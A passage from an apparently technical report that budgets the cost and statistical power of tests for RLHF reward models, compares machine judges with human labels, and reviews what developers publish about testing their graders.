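- **Retraining:** Five new models use resampled prompts and new seeds, and two more use other base models. All seven score the 48,000 responses.
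- **Best-of-16:** For 600 prompts, people compare the reward model's pick with a random response.
- **Policy training:** A short PPO run generates 100,000 responses. People then compare the trained policy with the starting one on 600 prompts.

One retraining takes as much arithmetic as 600,000 scoring passes, because it processes 200,000 responses at three passes each. PPO needs about ten passes per response if all its networks are the same size. The last column gives the smallest difference that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

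| Step | Scoring passes or equivalent | Human labels | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48,000 | 1,500 | 3.1 points from a fixed target, at 75% accuracy |
| Agreement among annotators | 0 | 400 | – |
| Comparison with previous model | 6,000 | 225 | 2.0 points |
| Rewording | 18,000 | 300 | – |
| Seven retrainings | 4,536,000 | 0 | – |
| Best-of-16 | 0 | 600 | A win rate of 55.7% instead of 50% |
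| Policy training | 1,000,000 | 600 | A win rate of 55.7% instead of 50% |
| Total | 5,608,000 | 3,625 | |

The 225 extra labels are the best value in the plan. They lower the smallest detectable difference between the two reward models from 2.8 points to 2.0, which would take another 1,500 labels with random pairs. These are differences in agreement with single labels. If each annotator matches the underlying view 84% of the time, a 2.0-point difference corresponds to about 2.9 points of accuracy against that view.

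The best-of-16 step is meant to catch rare errors. If one response in 1,000 is bad but gets a top score, about three of the 1,500 labelled pairs would contain one, but the reward model would pick one for nine or ten of the 600 prompts.

Human labels account for most of the cost, about $18,000 at an assumed $5 each. With 1,000 tokens per response, the computing would take about 62 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Real runs are less efficient, especially when generating text, but even 300 hours at an assumed $3 an hour would cost only $900. With 10 million preference pairs instead of 100,000, the seven retrainings could cost around $70,000 on the same assumptions, which is more than the labels.

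Machine labels would add little to this plan. If a judge with 68% agreement labelled 15,000 more pairs, its labels would add no more precision than about 150 human labels, which would cost $750. The machine labels would cost $1,200 at *JudgeLM*'s 2023 price, with each pair judged in both orders. A judge with 90% agreement and independent errors would add the equivalent of about 1,600 human labels, worth $8,000, so machine labels make sense for qualities on which judges and people rarely differ.

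Most of the plan's computing is needed only once per design. At each checkpoint, the developer can rescore the 3,000 pairs and their rewordings in about 16 minutes on the same processor, without new labels.

### What developers publish about their own tests

OpenAI publishes little about how it tests the reward models and graders it uses in training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) groups its methods into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. These methods examine the trained language model, and none of the headings mentions reward models or graders. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its headings cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents,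 but none is devoted to testing the grader.

In OpenAI's *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected scoring criteria from a crowd and found that scores based on them predicted human rankings not used to produce the criteria. This is the right kind of held-out test, but it was run on a research prototype. OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* describes a tool that lets customers test their own graders, but the company is now withdrawing the tool.

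*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned set of notes, describes a GPT-5-based grader of professional work, apparently one of OpenAI's. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. It agreed less well with the experts when it graded work by capable OpenAI models.

Developers may run many tests they don't publish. Those who release reward models openly, such as the Skywork team, report benchmark scores, but these don't measure how stable a model is under retraining or how it performs on a particular policy's responses. Outsiders can measure some of this when the weights are public. For a private reward model, they depend on the developer, who could publish accuracy on held-out labels, agreement among annotators and flip rates without releasing the model.
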